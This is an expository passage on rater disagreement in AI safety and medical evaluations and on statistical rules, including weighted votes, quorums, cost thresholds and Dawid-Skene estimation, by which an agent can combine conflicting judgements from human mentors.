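Clinicians sometimes mostly agree on cases involving suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users. Most of the users were meant to be at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. All three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases, and alpha was 0.77.

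The clinicians' rating form probably explains much of the difference. It split the judgement into 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts, and the worst item determined the rating. The clinicians also trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations.

Two other features of the study may have raised the agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test. Also, if a clinician found no sign of risk in a conversation, the form automatically marked the remaining aspects "not relevant", so one shared judgement could produce agreement on all five ratings. The high alpha shows that clinicians can apply the same rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules are right, and psychiatrist C might not accept them.

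OpenAI reports figures in between. In its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether more than 1,800 responses about serious mental health situations were desirable, and agreed in 71–77% of cases. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. If half of the responses were undesirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54, but if only a fifth were, it would be 0.09 to 0.28.

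The clinicians were judging difficult conversations, so their agreement rate is more informative than one measured on ordinary messages would be. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of all ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Two reviewers who each flagged that share of ordinary messages at random would agree 99.9% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice from AI systems. The physicians decided whether a response met a given criterion, such as referring an emergency to a doctor. They did not all agree in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, about 35% of pairs would have disagreed by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore a little under 0.4.

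AI graders agreed with these physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares them by macro F1, a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even if one is rare. The physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues' answers, and the AI model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698. An agent could not settle the disputed cases by asking such a model, because a high score shows only that the model's answers resemble the average physician's.

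Differences in leniency explain very little of the disagreement among physicians in HealthBench. Differences between individual physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in their answers, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. This conflicts with the large, constant differences between psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. The question format is a likely reason, since a question about one criterion with two possible answers leaves less room for personal habits than a five-point scale for empathy.

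Raters disagreed more often when information was missing than when medicine had no clear answer. Panels of physicians had separately labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. The raters disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where medicine had no clear answer, and 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. One plausible explanation, which Psychiatrist B gave Jafari and colleagues, is that raters who don't know the patient have to imagine one, and may imagine different people. Even so, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

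### Disagreement in the middle of the scale

People tend to agree about clear cases and split on borderline ones. In another study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reached 75.3% agreement overall but only 48% on atypia.

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of requests to chatbots. Six university students rated prompts as completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, or completely harmful. On the 225 prompts that more than one student rated, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. After the researchers merged the four levels into "safe" and "harmful", kappa was 0.55.

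Raters who chose neighbouring levels could still disagree about whether a prompt was safe, because two of those levels lie on either side of the line between safe and harmful. If about half of the labels were "harmful", a kappa of 0.55 means that about 22% of pairs disagreed about which side of that line a prompt belonged on. For an agent that must either act or refrain, a small disagreement across the line has the same effect as a large one.

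Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts, which AI classifiers had given a 35–65% probability of being harmful. But students could set aside prompts that were too ambiguous to label, which probably raised agreement.

In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), student annotators from Southeast Asia labelled prompts and responses about things people should not do in their countries. They agreed well on "safe" and "harmful" but poorly on "sensitive", the middle label for content that might upset some people without hurting anyone. One example of such content is a request for help with a letter to the King of Thailand criticising the government.

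This result is partly circular. Four people labelled each item, and Tasawong and colleagues recorded it as "sensitive" if no label won a majority, so low agreement was one way an item could get that label. Still, the category was large, containing about half of the prompts in this part of the dataset.

An agent whose mentors label a case "sensitive" still needs a rule for deciding whether to treat it as safe or harmful. Tasawong and colleagues needed such a rule to test safety filters that recognise only those two classes. They counted sensitive prompts as safe, because the chatbot could still answer with care, and sensitive responses as harmful.

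### Who the annotators are

Earlier work had shown that agreement depends on whom you ask and how you measure it. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the more closely controlled part, 123 Americans, recruited to balance age and ethnic groups, each rated the same 350 conversations for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. Aroyo and colleagues kept the ratings of 104 of them.

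With 104 ratings per conversation, researchers can see whether a label reflects a consensus or a narrow majority, which they can't see with only three. Trust and safety experts also labeled each conversation and judged how harmful it was. They rated more than 40% of the conversations benign, and the rest fell about evenly into debatable, moderate and extreme harm.

Latino and Latina raters agreed with each other significantly more than members of other groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability. But when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of each group that chose its most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters, of whom there were only 13, agreed least. Part of the difference may come from the problem described earlier, since a group that calls almost everything safe will have a large majority whether or not its members notice the same dangers.

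Aroyo and colleagues removed the ratings of 19 people, including some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. A slightly looser version of the same-label test, applied to boundaries alone, would have excluded psychiatrist C. Uniform answers can come from carelessness or from a strict standard, and you can't tell which from the answers alone.

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied people's reasons for their judgements. They showed 637 annotators a total of 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts, and analysed the 5,372 comments the annotators chose to leave. Many annotators were not answering the question the researchers had asked. Some judged the prompt instead of the image, and some treated a distorted face as a sign of harm. A picture of a man covered in red paint alarmed people who thought the paint could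 pass for blood.

The annotators also rated, from 0 to 4, how harmful each image was to them and how harmful others would find it. All groups gave higher scores for others, but the size of the gap varied. White annotators averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black annotators averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Women gave higher scores than men on both questions. The difference in the gap between men and women hardly changed when Wang and colleagues left out the 350 sexual or gender-related images, so women's higher scores weren't just a reaction to how the images portrayed women.

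Agreement was slightly lower on images whose comments an AI model classified as mentioning care for others or moral purity. This is weak evidence that moral values cause disagreement, since annotators commented on only 16.8% of the images they rated and a third never commented. The case is stronger for naming who might come to harm when asking mentors whether something is "harmful", because they may otherwise be thinking of different victims.

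### Does disagreement grow with the stakes?

Jafari and colleagues' study provides the most direct test, because the same psychiatrists used the same scales to rate messages of low, moderate and high severity. On a five-point scale, their scores differed from the average by 0.512, 0.497 and 0.552 points, respectively. Disagreement was greatest for high-severity messages, but only by about 0.05 points, and it was lower for moderate-severity messages than for low-severity ones.

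HealthBench reports a similar result. Physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, somewhat more than the 22.5% overall, but they disagreed in 30.0% of cases about whether a response should have asked for more context, which is usually less urgent. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study agreed well about suicide, where the stakes are very high.

High stakes alone therefore seem to add little disagreement. Vague criteria, missing information and closeness to the line between safe and harmful seem to matter more. High-stakes cases may often have these features, which would explain why suicide looks so contentious in one study and not in another. The studies conflict on how much disagreement better instructions could remove. Bentley and colleagues' results suggest they could remove a great deal, while Jafari and colleagues expect more calibration to produce conformity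 instead of real agreement. Researchers could test this by having psychiatrists like A, B and C rate the same responses with both forms.

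## How should conflicting answers be combined when each mentor's reliability is known?

An agent that knows how reliable each mentor is can use probability theory to find the best way to combine their conflicting answers. It also needs to know the base rate of harm and how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the warfarin case, either of these can change the decision that the mentors' answers alone would give.

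### Following the majority

The simplest rule is to do what most of the mentors say. Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, supports this rule when the mentors are independent and better than chance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it also assumes that the question has two possible answers and that every voter has the same chance p of being right. For an odd number n of voters, the majority is then right with probability

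P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over every h above n/2

C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of n, so the formula adds up the chances of all outcomes in which more than half the voters are right. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 83.7% with five and 92.2% with eleven. If p is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as n grows. Real groups don't approach certainty even when p is high, because their members' mistakes are not independent.

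The assumption of equal skill does not hold for the warfarin mentors. The cardiologist is right 90% of the time, and her two colleagues are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 44.1% of cases, the cardiologist and exactly one colleague in 37.8%, and only the two colleagues in 4.9%. A majority vote is therefore right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than asking the cardiologist alone.

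Majority voting can also fail when every mentor has high overall accuracy. If each mentor has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.99, and 5% of cases are harmful, each is right in 96% of cases, nearly always by saying "safe". But a majority of three such mentors catches only 35% of the harmful cases, and a majority of eleven catches 25%. The theorem holds for both harmful and safe cases only if each mentor is right more than half the time in both.

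### Weighting votes by skill

Suppose for now that harmful and safe proposals are equally common and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The agent can then compare how likely the three answers would be in each case. If the dose increase is harmful, the cardiologist is right and both colleagues are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If the increase is safe, she is wrong and they are both right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The probability of harm is therefore 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or about 62%, so the agent should leave the dose unchanged.

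Multiplying the probabilities this way relies on conditional independence, the assumption that once the true answer is fixed, one mentor's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A mentor with accuracy p who answers "harmful" multiplies the odds of harm by p/(1 − p), and one who answers "safe" divides them by the same number. Each vote therefore has the weight

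w = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is the log-odds that the mentor is right. The agent adds up the weights on each side and follows the heavier side. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). The cardiologist's weight is 2.20 and each colleague's is 0.85, so she outvotes the two of them together.

Under these assumptions, no other rule is right more often than the Nitzan-Paroush rule. The agent must choose "harmful" or "safe", and the rule picks the one more likely to be true given the mentors' answers. A rule that sometimes picked the less likely one would be less accurate in those cases and no more accurate in the rest.

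In this group, the rule means always following the cardiologist, who is right 90% of the time. Nitzan and Paroush (1984) showed in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* that, under even conditions, one expert should decide alone exactly when that expert's weight exceeds everyone else's combined. The cardiologist only just qualifies. If her colleagues were each right more than 75% of the time, they would outweigh her when they agreed. If they were each right 80% of the time, following the majority would be the best rule, with an accuracy of 92.8%. With four colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, the agent should overrule the cardiologist only when all four contradict her, which would raise its accuracy to 91.7%.

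*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that, under even conditions, the best rule for two experts who are both right more than half the time is to follow the better one whenever they differ. The less skilled expert's opinion therefore never changes the decision.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example in which weaker members help. Two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the strong members alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because it follows the two strong members when they agree and uses the majority of the other three to break the tie when they don't.

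A person's weight in this scheme depends only on that person's accuracy, so the agent can calculate it once and keep it when the panel changes. Whether that person's answer can change the result also depends on the other members' weights. The family doctor's weight of 0.85 is too small to change the result on a panel with the cardiologist and the pharmacist, but it would break a tie between two cardiologists.

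Small errors in the weights often don't change the group's decisions, because different weights can let the same combinations of experts outvote the rest. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, consider five experts with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. With the correct weights, the best expert decides alone and the group is right 90% of the time. With equal weights, it is right 82% of the time. With quite inaccurate weights, set by a judge who is right only 60% of the time, it is still right 89.8% of the time. The paper also cites simulations by Baharad and colleagues in which equal weights did nearly as well as optimal weights, although the difference depended on how much the experts varied in skill.

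Overrating one mentor is more dangerous, because the weights grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. A mentor rated at 99.9% has a weight of 6.9 and outvotes eight colleagues rated at 70%. If that mentor's true accuracy is 90%, the agent should have followed the eight colleagues instead.

A mentor who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so the agent should count that mentor's answer as evidence for the opposite answer. *Online Mixture of Experts* gives an example in which one expert is right 60% of the time and another 10% of the time. The best rule reverses every answer the second expert gives and is right 90% of the time. This is risky with people because, as Abramowitz and Mattei point out, an expert who knows about the negative weight might reverse their own vote before casting it.

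### How often the weighted vote is wrong

With three mentors, the agent can list all eight combinations of answers and add up the chances of the ones that lead to a mistake. The list doubles with every further mentor, so for large panels it helps to have a formula. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, measure the strength of a panel by its committee potential:

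Φ = Σ (pᵢ − ½) · ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Each mentor contributes their weight multiplied by how far their accuracy exceeds one half. A mentor with an accuracy of 0.9 contributes 0.88 and one with an accuracy of 0.7 contributes 0.17, so the cardiologist contributes as much as five of her colleagues.

The potential comes from the way the rule fails. The weighted vote is wrong when the mentors who are right hold no more than half of the total weight. On average they hold more than half, and the surplus is exactly Φ. A mistake requires bad luck large enough to wipe out that surplus, which becomes less likely as Φ grows. Berend and Kontorovich proved that

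3 / (4 · [1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]) ≤ probability of error ≤ exp(−Φ/2)

The error therefore goes to zero if and only if Φ grows without limit. This result covers panels whose members differ in skill, which Condorcet's original theorem does not.

For a small panel, the bounds are too loose to be useful. The three warfarin mentors have a potential of 1.22, which puts their error between 0.0008 and 0.54. The true error is 0.10. An agent that relied on the upper bound would conclude that its mentors might be no better than a coin toss.

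Hoeffding's inequality, a more standard tool, gives an even looser upper bound of 0.62. It is also weak for panels with one outstanding member. As the cardiologist's accuracy approaches 100%, the true error approaches zero, but Hoeffding's bound approaches 0.61. Berend and Kontorovich used a sharper inequality that accounts for each mentor's accuracy, and their bound approaches zero in this case.

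*Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) narrows the range considerably. For the warfarin mentors, its lower and upper bounds on the error are 0.07 and 0.25. If mentors are each right 70% of the time, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% requires 55 of them under the older upper bound and 45 under the newer one. Both guarantees assume that the mentors' answers are conditionally independent, which is implausible for 45 doctors.

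### One-sided mentors and rare harms

The rule so far gives a mentor's "harmful" and "safe" answers the same weight, which suits only mentors whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) mentions a physician who relies on a test that over-diagnoses a condition. This physician finds most of the sick patients but wrongly diagnoses many healthy ones.

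The agent can allow for this by giving the two answers different weights. If a mentor has sensitivity s and specificity c, then

- the answer "harmful" adds ln(s / (1 − c)) to the log-odds of harm;
- the answer "safe" adds ln((1 − s) / c), which is normally negative.

Suppose the cardiologist has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.81. Her accuracy is still 90% when harmful and safe cases are equally common, but she now raises many false alarms. Her "harmful" therefore adds only 1.65, which her colleagues' two "safe" answers narrowly outweigh. Her "safe" would subtract 4.39, enough to decide almost any disagreement.

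A mentor who is wrong more often than right can still be useful. In another example from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, three quarters of cases are of one kind, and a committee member recognises that kind a third of the time and the other kind three quarters of the time. This person is wrong in 56% of cases, but their vote still carries some information because they are more likely to report the common kind when the case is of that kind (33%) than when it isn't (25%).

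The sum also includes the base rate, expressed as the log-odds of harm before any mentor has answered. Sevüktekin and Singer (2023) acknowledge in *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* that analyses of expert voting commonly assume this term is zero, which means that half of all cases are harmful. Few clinics would see that many harmful proposals. If the agent can estimate the risk for this particular patient, it should use that estimate instead of the general base rate, provided the estimate doesn't rest on the same evidence as the mentors' answers.

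With the original accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the same answers lead to very different probabilities of harm:

| Who answers "harmful" | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| One colleague | 10.0% | 0.58% | 0.11% |
| Both colleagues | 37.7% | 3.1% | 0.61% |
| Cardiologist only | 62.3% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Cardiologist and one colleague | 90.0% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
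| All three | 98.0% | 72.1% | 33.1% |

At a 5% base rate of harm, the chance of harm is 8% when only the cardiologist objects. If the agent's only goal were to be right as often as possible, it should raise the dose unless all three mentors objected, because no other combination of answers makes harm more likely than not.

Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* shows that a similar rule applies when people state a degree of belief instead of answering yes or no. If the agent knows how often the cardiologist says "70% sure" in harmful cases and how often in safe ones, the weight of that answer is the logarithm of the ratio of those two frequencies.

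### When one mistake costs more than the other

Being right as often as possible is the wrong aim when a brain haemorrhage is one of the possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that the action is harmful. If the agent acts, its expected loss is q times the cost of harm. If it blocks the action, its expected loss is (1 − q) times the cost of blocking, meaning what the patient loses when the agent withholds something safe and useful. Blocking is better when the first loss is larger than the second, which is when

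q > cost of blocking / (cost of blocking + cost of harm)

Doctors have used the same reasoning since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the formula for blocking applied to treatment. The benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it hurts a patient who doesn't.

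If harm is 100 times as bad as blocking, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Comparing the table with this threshold gives three quite different policies.

At a base rate of 50%, the agent should block the increase even when all three mentors say "safe", because a 2% chance of harm remains. No set of answers would change its decision, so it has no reason to ask. Nitzan and Paroush also showed that consulting anyone is pointless if the base rate and the costs together outweigh even a unanimous answer from the mentors. For these three mentors and costs, asking can change the decision only if the base rate is between 0.02% and 33%.

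At a base rate of 1%, if only the cardiologist answers "harmful", the chance of harm is 1.6%, so the agent should block. If only one colleague objects, the chance is 0.11%, and if both colleagues object but the cardiologist does not, it is 0.61%, so the agent should act in either case. The low base rate almost exactly offsets the severity of the harm, so the cardiologist's answer alone again determines the decision.

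At a base rate of 5%, the agent should block if the cardiologist objects or if both her colleagues do. At this rate, a second opinion can be worth having even from a less skilled mentor. If the agent asks only the cardiologist and she says "safe", it should act. If it then asks the pharmacist, who says "harmful", the probability of harm rises to 1.3% and the agent should block.

The whole rule fits on one line. The agent should block if

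(sum of the weights of the answers) + ln(base rate / (1 − base rate)) + ln(cost of harm / cost of blocking) > 0

where each "harmful" counts as positive and each "safe" as negative. This is Nitzan and Paroush's 1984 theorem, which they proved for mentors whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. With one-sided mentors, the two formulas from the previous section supply the weights.

A clinic will rarely know that harm is exactly 100 times as bad as blocking, and it usually doesn't need to. At the 5% base rate, the cardiologist's lone warning justifies blocking whenever harm is at least 12 times as bad, so people who put the ratio at 20 and people who put it at 1,000 can agree to block. An objection from one colleague alone justifies blocking only if harm is more than 171 times as bad.

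### Quorums and vetoes

Many organisations count objections without weighting them. A quorum is the number of mentors who must report harm before the system treats the case as harmful. A quorum of one gives every mentor a veto, a simple majority is the smallest quorum above half the panel, and a quorum equal to the size of the panel means that every mentor must report harm to stop the action.

When the mentors are equally skilled, a quorum loses nothing compared with weights, and the formula above gives the right one. For n mentors with weight w each, the agent should block when the number of "harmful" answers exceeds

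n/2 − [ln(base rate / (1 − base rate)) + ln(cost of harm / cost of blocking)] / 2w

For five mentors who are each right 80% of the time, every possible quorum is the best one under some conditions:

| Base rate | Cost of harm relative to blocking | Best quorum out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 times | 1 (any mentor can veto) |
| 5% | 100 times | 2 |
| 1% | 100 times | 3 (simple majority) |
| 5% | equal | 4 |
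| 1% | equal | 5 (all must object) |

People who argue about whether a safety panel should decide by veto or majority may therefore really disagree about how common or severe harm is. Panel size also matters. The bracketed term doesn't depend on n, so in the first row the threshold is 1.7 votes below half whether the panel has five members or fifty. The best quorum, as a share of the panel, therefore moves towards one half as the panel grows, so a single-veto rule that suits five mentors would be far too cautious for fifty.

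When mentors differ in skill, counting objections costs something. Take 1,000 proposed dose changes, of which 50 are harmful, and let each wrongly blocked change cost 1 and each harmful change that goes ahead cost 100:

| Rule for blocking | Harmful changes missed | Safe changes blocked | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three object | 28.0 | 9 | 96.4% | 2,804 |
| At least two object | 6.6 | 125 | 86.8% | 785 |
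| Cardiologist objects | 5.0 | 95 | 90.0% | 595 |
| Anyone objects | 0.5 | 531 | 46.9% | 576 |
| Cardiologist or both colleagues object | 2.6 | 172 | 82.6% | 427 |

The most accurate of these rules has by far the highest loss, because its accuracy comes from approving safe changes rather than catching unsafe ones. The single veto is wrong more often than it is right, but its loss is still lower than that of a majority vote. However, it blocks over half of the safe changes, and a clinic that gets so many false alarms may start ignoring them. The weighted rule has about a quarter less loss than the best simple quorum because it weights the cardiologist's objection differently from a colleague's.

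A quorum rule, which blocks a case once a set number of mentors flag it as harmful, can work well on panels where majority voting fails. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, argue that majority voting is often not the best rule when false alarms and missed cases count as separate errors. Suppose eleven mentors judge independently, and each recognises 40% of harmful cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. A majority vote catches 25% of harmful cases, while a quorum of three catches 88% and blocks fewer than one in 5,000 safe cases. The quorum works because three out of eleven, or 27%, lies between the mentors' 1% false alarm rate and their 40% detection rate.

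Mentors who know how their answers will be combined may change them to suit the rule. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a committee of three in which one member is always right and the others are right two times out of three. If everyone votes honestly, a simple majority is right in eight cases out of nine. But if one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the expert decides, so the committee is always right. Honest voting is rational under the best weighted rule, because the weights already adjust for differences in skill, so weaker members don't need to do so by changing their votes. But if the agent uses a plain quorum, a mentor may hold back an objection, assuming that someone better qualified will raise it. The agent could reduce this risk by asking for each mentor's own judgement and not announcing how it will count the votes.

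### Radiologists reading mammograms

Testing these rules requires many experts who judge the same cases independently, and cases whose true answer is known. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) meets both requirements, with 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. In each reading, the radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of the women without it.

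Wolf and colleagues drew groups of up to 15 radiologists at random and combined their readings by three rules. The first followed the majority. The second used a quorum. They set it halfway between the group's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate on half of the mammograms, then tested it on the other half. The third also weighted each radiologist by the log-odds of their accuracy, as in the Nitzan-Paroush rule. They repeated the procedure 2,500 times for each rule and group size.

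All three rules caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than both the average radiologist and the best one in the group. The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate than the plain quorum, which was more accurate than the majority. Most of the gain came from having several readers, and it levelled off at around nine. The majority rule caught the most cancers, but a lower quorum than the one Wolf and colleagues set would have caught more.

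They then moved the quorum to see what a group of five could achieve:

| | Cancers recalled | Women without cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Average single radiologist | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Five radiologists, quorum set to catch more cancers | 86.1% | about 33.6% |
| Five radiologists, quorum set to avoid false alarms | about 76.2% | 22.6% |

A group of radiologists can therefore catch about ten more of every hundred cancers without recalling more healthy women, or recall a third fewer healthy women without missing more cancers. Choosing between these depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary recall, which can't be determined from the radiologists' accuracy.

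The gains are much smaller than the theory predicts. If five radiologists of average skill made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch 91% of the cancers and recall only 21% of the women without cancer. The actual groups could not come close to both figures at once. Some mammograms probably mislead most of the radiologists who read them, and no way of counting votes can correct a mistake that nearly all of them make.

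Majority voting also suits the warfarin mentors less well than the radiologists. The plain majority succeeded in the mammography groups, which shows that no member was so much better than the rest that the others' votes became worthless. In a group of one clear expert and two weaker colleagues, a majority vote does worse than the expert alone.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The calculations so far were based on the assumption that blocking a safe action does little harm, which is often false in medicine. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two treatment decisions. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy.

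Suppose an agent proposes a malaria drug, and withholding it from a patient who needs it does 100 times as much harm as giving it to one who doesn't. The agent should then withhold the drug only if the probability that the patient doesn't need it is above 100/101, or about 99%. If half of such patients need the drug and five mentors are each right 80% of the time, all five would have to object. Giving every mentor a veto as a safety measure would leave many patients who need the drug untreated.

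The harm from blocking an action also depends on the patient's condition. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, which discusses an infection of the membranes around the brain, notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, and that the threshold moves as the patient gets better or worse. An agent that blocks an action should therefore repeat the calculation when new observations come in, even if no mentor has changed their mind.

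The harm from blocking grows with the length of the delay. In the warfarin case, suppose that each day without a needed increase does 1 unit of harm, a harmful increase does 100, and the base rate is 5%. If only the cardiologist objects, the increase has an 8% chance of being harmful. If the agent must either raise the dose now or leave it unchanged until the next appointment, it should leave it unchanged when the appointment is at most eight days away and raise it otherwise.

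The agent may also have a better option than raising the dose now, which has an expected loss of 8.0, or waiting 30 days for an appointment, which has an expected loss of 27.6. It could hold the dose for three days while the clinic runs another blood test. The expected loss would then be 2.8 for the delay, plus the expected loss from any mistakes that remain after the test. If those mistakes add less than 5.2, the short hold is the best choice. For a more urgent condition, with a loss of 10 for each day of waiting, the same three-day delay would have an expected loss of 27.6, and the agent should raise the dose at once despite the cardiologist's objection.

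## How can reliability be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

A clinic that wants to weight its mentors' votes rarely has a record of how often each mentor has been right, but it can easily record how often they agree with each other. If at least three mentors make their mistakes independently, the clinic can work out each mentor's accuracy from these agreement rates.

### What agreement reveals

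Take the three warfarin mentors, who are each equally accurate on harmful and safe cases. Two mentors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so mentors i and j with accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ agree in a share pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) of cases. Doubling this share and subtracting one gives

aᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Each factor measures how much better than a coin toss a mentor is, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection. Three mentors give three such products. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third isolates one mentor:

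2p₁ − 1 = √(a₁₂ · a₁₃ / a₂₃)

The cardiologist agrees with each of her colleagues in 66% of cases, and they agree with each other in 58%. So a₁₂ and a₁₃ are 0.32, and a₂₃ is 0.16. The formula gives √(0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16) = 0.8, which means her accuracy is 0.9. She stands out because her colleagues agree with her more often than with each other.

The formula is sensitive to small errors in the agreement rates. If the two colleagues agreed in 55% of cases instead of 58%, the formula would put the cardiologist's accuracy at just over 100%. In a record of 200 cases, chance alone could easily cause a difference of that size.

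With only two mentors, the agent has one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies. An agreement rate of 66% fits accuracies of 90% and 70%, 78% and 78%, or 100% and 66%.

The same problem arises when sensitivity and specificity differ. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) compared the number of unknowns (the base rate and each mentor's sensitivity and specificity) with the number of independent facts in the data (how often each combination of answers occurs).

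| Mentors | Unknowns | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three mentors are just enough to estimate reliability, but they provide only as many facts as there are unknowns. The estimates can therefore usually reproduce the data exactly even if the mentors' mistakes are not independent, so a good fit is weak evidence that the assumptions hold. With a fourth mentor, the agent has six more facts than unknowns and can use them to test the assumptions.

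Two mentors can be enough if the cases fall into two groups with different base rates. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, group cases by whether an AI system scores them as low-risk or high-risk. Suppose 2% of the low-risk cases and 20% of the high-risk cases are harmful, though nobody knows these figures. Between the two groups, the share of "harmful" answers rises by 14.4 percentage points for the cardiologist and 7.2 for the family doctor, so the cardiologist's answers respond twice as strongly to real harm. By also using how often both mentors answer "harmful" in each group, the agent can solve for both base rates and all four error rates.

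This works only if each mentor's error rates are the same in both groups. Walter and Irwig give mammography as a possible exception, because breast tissue changes with age and the error rates may therefore differ between younger and older women.

### The Dawid-Skene model

An agent in a clinic needs a method that allows for mentors whose errors tend to go in one direction and for mentors who answer only some of the cases. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the standard method, developed to estimate errors in patient records. It uses a latent class model, in which each case has a true category that nobody observes and that the mentors report with error.

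The model has two sets of unknowns. The first is πₖ, the share of cases whose true category is k. With two categories, this is just the base rate. The other is an error table for each mentor, where θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that mentor j answers l when the truth is k. A mentor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 has this table:

| Truth | Mentor answers "harmful" | Mentor answers "safe" |
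|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Safe | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Let yᵢⱼ be mentor j's answer in case i. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the likelihood, which is the probability of all the recorded answers, as

Pr(y) = Πᵢ Σₖ πₖ · Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

For each possible true answer to a case, the formula multiplies that answer's base rate by the probability of each mentor's response given that truth. It adds these products to get a total for the case, then multiplies the totals across cases. The agent leaves out any mentor who did not answer the case. Multiplying the mentors' probabilities assumes that their responses are conditionally independent given the truth, which often fails in practice.

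The agent looks for the base rate and error tables that make the likelihood as large as possible. This would be simple if it knew the truth in each case, because it could count each mentor's mistakes. It would also be simple to infer the truth if the agent knew the error tables. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two easier problems:

1. In the E-step, the agent treats its current error tables as correct and calculates the probability that each case is harmful. For category k, this is πₖ · Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all categories. This is the same calculation as the weighted vote with a base rate.
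2. In the M-step, it treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates the base rate and the error tables. A case with a 70% probability of harm counts as 0.7 of a harmful case and 0.3 of a safe one.

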